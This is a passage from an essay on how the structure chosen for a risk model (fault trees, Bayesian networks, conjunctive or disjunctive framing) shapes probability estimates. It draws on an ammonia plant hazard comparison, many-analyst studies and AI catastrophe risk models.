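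The unloading arm is a real example of splitting a node. One team divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. The team had failure data only for the first cause and guessed the other three. Those guesses made up most of its total, which was 350 times as high as the next highest estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues treat this as exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but it is easy to imagine a truck driving off while still connected, and the other teams' figures could be low because they left that out. The comparison shows how much the split mattered, but not which team was right.

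The seventh team gave no frequencies. It counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident, and by that count the rupture of a truck's tank was among the most likely. The other six teams all put it among the least likely. Anyone who looked only at the numerical estimates would have seen full agreement on this point.

Lauridsen and colleagues couldn't feed the same inputs into all the teams' fault trees and event trees, because the trees contained different basic events. They therefore couldn't separate disagreement about data from disagreement about structure. They write that different ways of dividing up a system should in theory give similar frequencies, but that in practice the choice can bias the result. They also cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams, as one would expect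 if each team had varied its numbers but not its structure.

According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the teams were meant to work independently. But they held workshops between the phases and agreed on some assumptions there. Such contact usually brings estimates closer together, so fully separate teams might have differed even more.

Scientists have made similar comparisons in many-analyst studies, which give separate teams the same data and question to analyse statistically. One of the first, which *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (2022) re-examines, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams could use any statistical model, but all had to report an odds ratio so that their answers could be compared. AI modellers would need a common scale for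 the same reason, and could use the log-odds of one agreed outcome.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) recounts that teams in these studies regularly reach conflicting conclusions. In one study, 73 teams produced substantially different estimates from the same data on immigration policy. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports that the teams' expertise didn't explain the variation, so choosing the best-qualified team would not have settled which answer to believe. These teams all worked from data, whereas people who model AI catastrophe rely mostly on judgment, which leaves more room for their choices to affect the answer.

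Averaging many such answers helps less than it seems to. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that standard methods for combining results assume that each result comes from separate data, while analyses of a single dataset share any flaws in it. AI risk models that draw on the same literature likewise share any flaws in that literature.

Language models can imitate independent teams at lower cost. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, AI analysts tested a hypothesis on each of three datasets, using different underlying models and prompt framings. They often reached opposite conclusions about whether the same data supported the hypothesis.

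*Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2024) asked nine simulated experts to propose the structure of a Bayesian network, then counted how many arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into another. The graphs differed significantly, though GPT-4's were more alike than GPT-3.5's, which varied the most. Greater agreement isn't necessarily a good sign, because nine experts simulated by one model probably overlook the same things. Counting arrows also doesn't measure how much the final probability would change, which is what matters for framing. Meyer's AMTAIR could help researchers measure that for AI risk.

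### The missing measurement for AI risk

The closest figures for AI catastrophe come from Bates's survey, where the average direct answer was 23.2% and the average product of each person's own six answers was 2.3%. Both are geometric means of odds, so they can go directly into the formula, which gives a difference of about 2.5. This means the odds were about 13 times as high when people answered directly. However, the survey compares a direct question with a conjunctive one, rather than a conjunctive description with a disjunctive one. Soares's answers of 77% and 69% are 0.4 apart on the same scale, but both of his versions were conjunctive.

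None of the larger projects measured the gap between framings either. The MTAIR team never built its disjunctive model, Good Judgment had no second group to compare, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how far framing moves an estimate. So we can't tell from these projects how large the effect is among people who study AI risk, or whether a network or a question tree reduces it.

### What critics can do with a visible structure

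A model may be worth building even if it doesn't remove framing effects. Jackson and colleagues argue that building one is useful even before it has numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. If someone only states that the risk is 5%, a critic can only agree or disagree. Because Carlsmith wrote down his premises, Soares could say which ones he rejected, and the PIBBSS fellows could object to the one about a trillion dollars of damage.

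The ammonia plant is good evidence for this view. The project's coordinators could trace the outlying estimate to its source because the team had written down the four causes and a figure for each. If the team had guessed a single frequency for the whole accident, nobody could have found the three unsupported guesses behind it. Splitting the estimate into causes probably contributed a lot to the discrepancy, but it also allowed other people to explain it.

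Critics can most easily challenge the choices that appear in the diagram. They can ask why the modeller set a node's threshold at a trillion dollars, or whether each arrow belongs. Missing nodes are harder to spot, and a critic is more likely to find one by listing the nodes they would include before looking at the model.

Critics also need access to the model. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted to share the general lessons of risk models widely but restrict detailed scenarios and parts of the structure to trusted technical bodies, because the details could help attackers. This is reasonable for a model of a biological attack, but most readers would then see the final percentage and have to trust someone else's judgment about the framing.

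Modellers choose a structure before they estimate any probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that these choices are hard to revisit afterwards. Once nine experts have each made 50 estimates, few modellers will want to add another node to the network. Modellers who want useful criticism should therefore publish the graph before asking anyone to estimate its probabilities.
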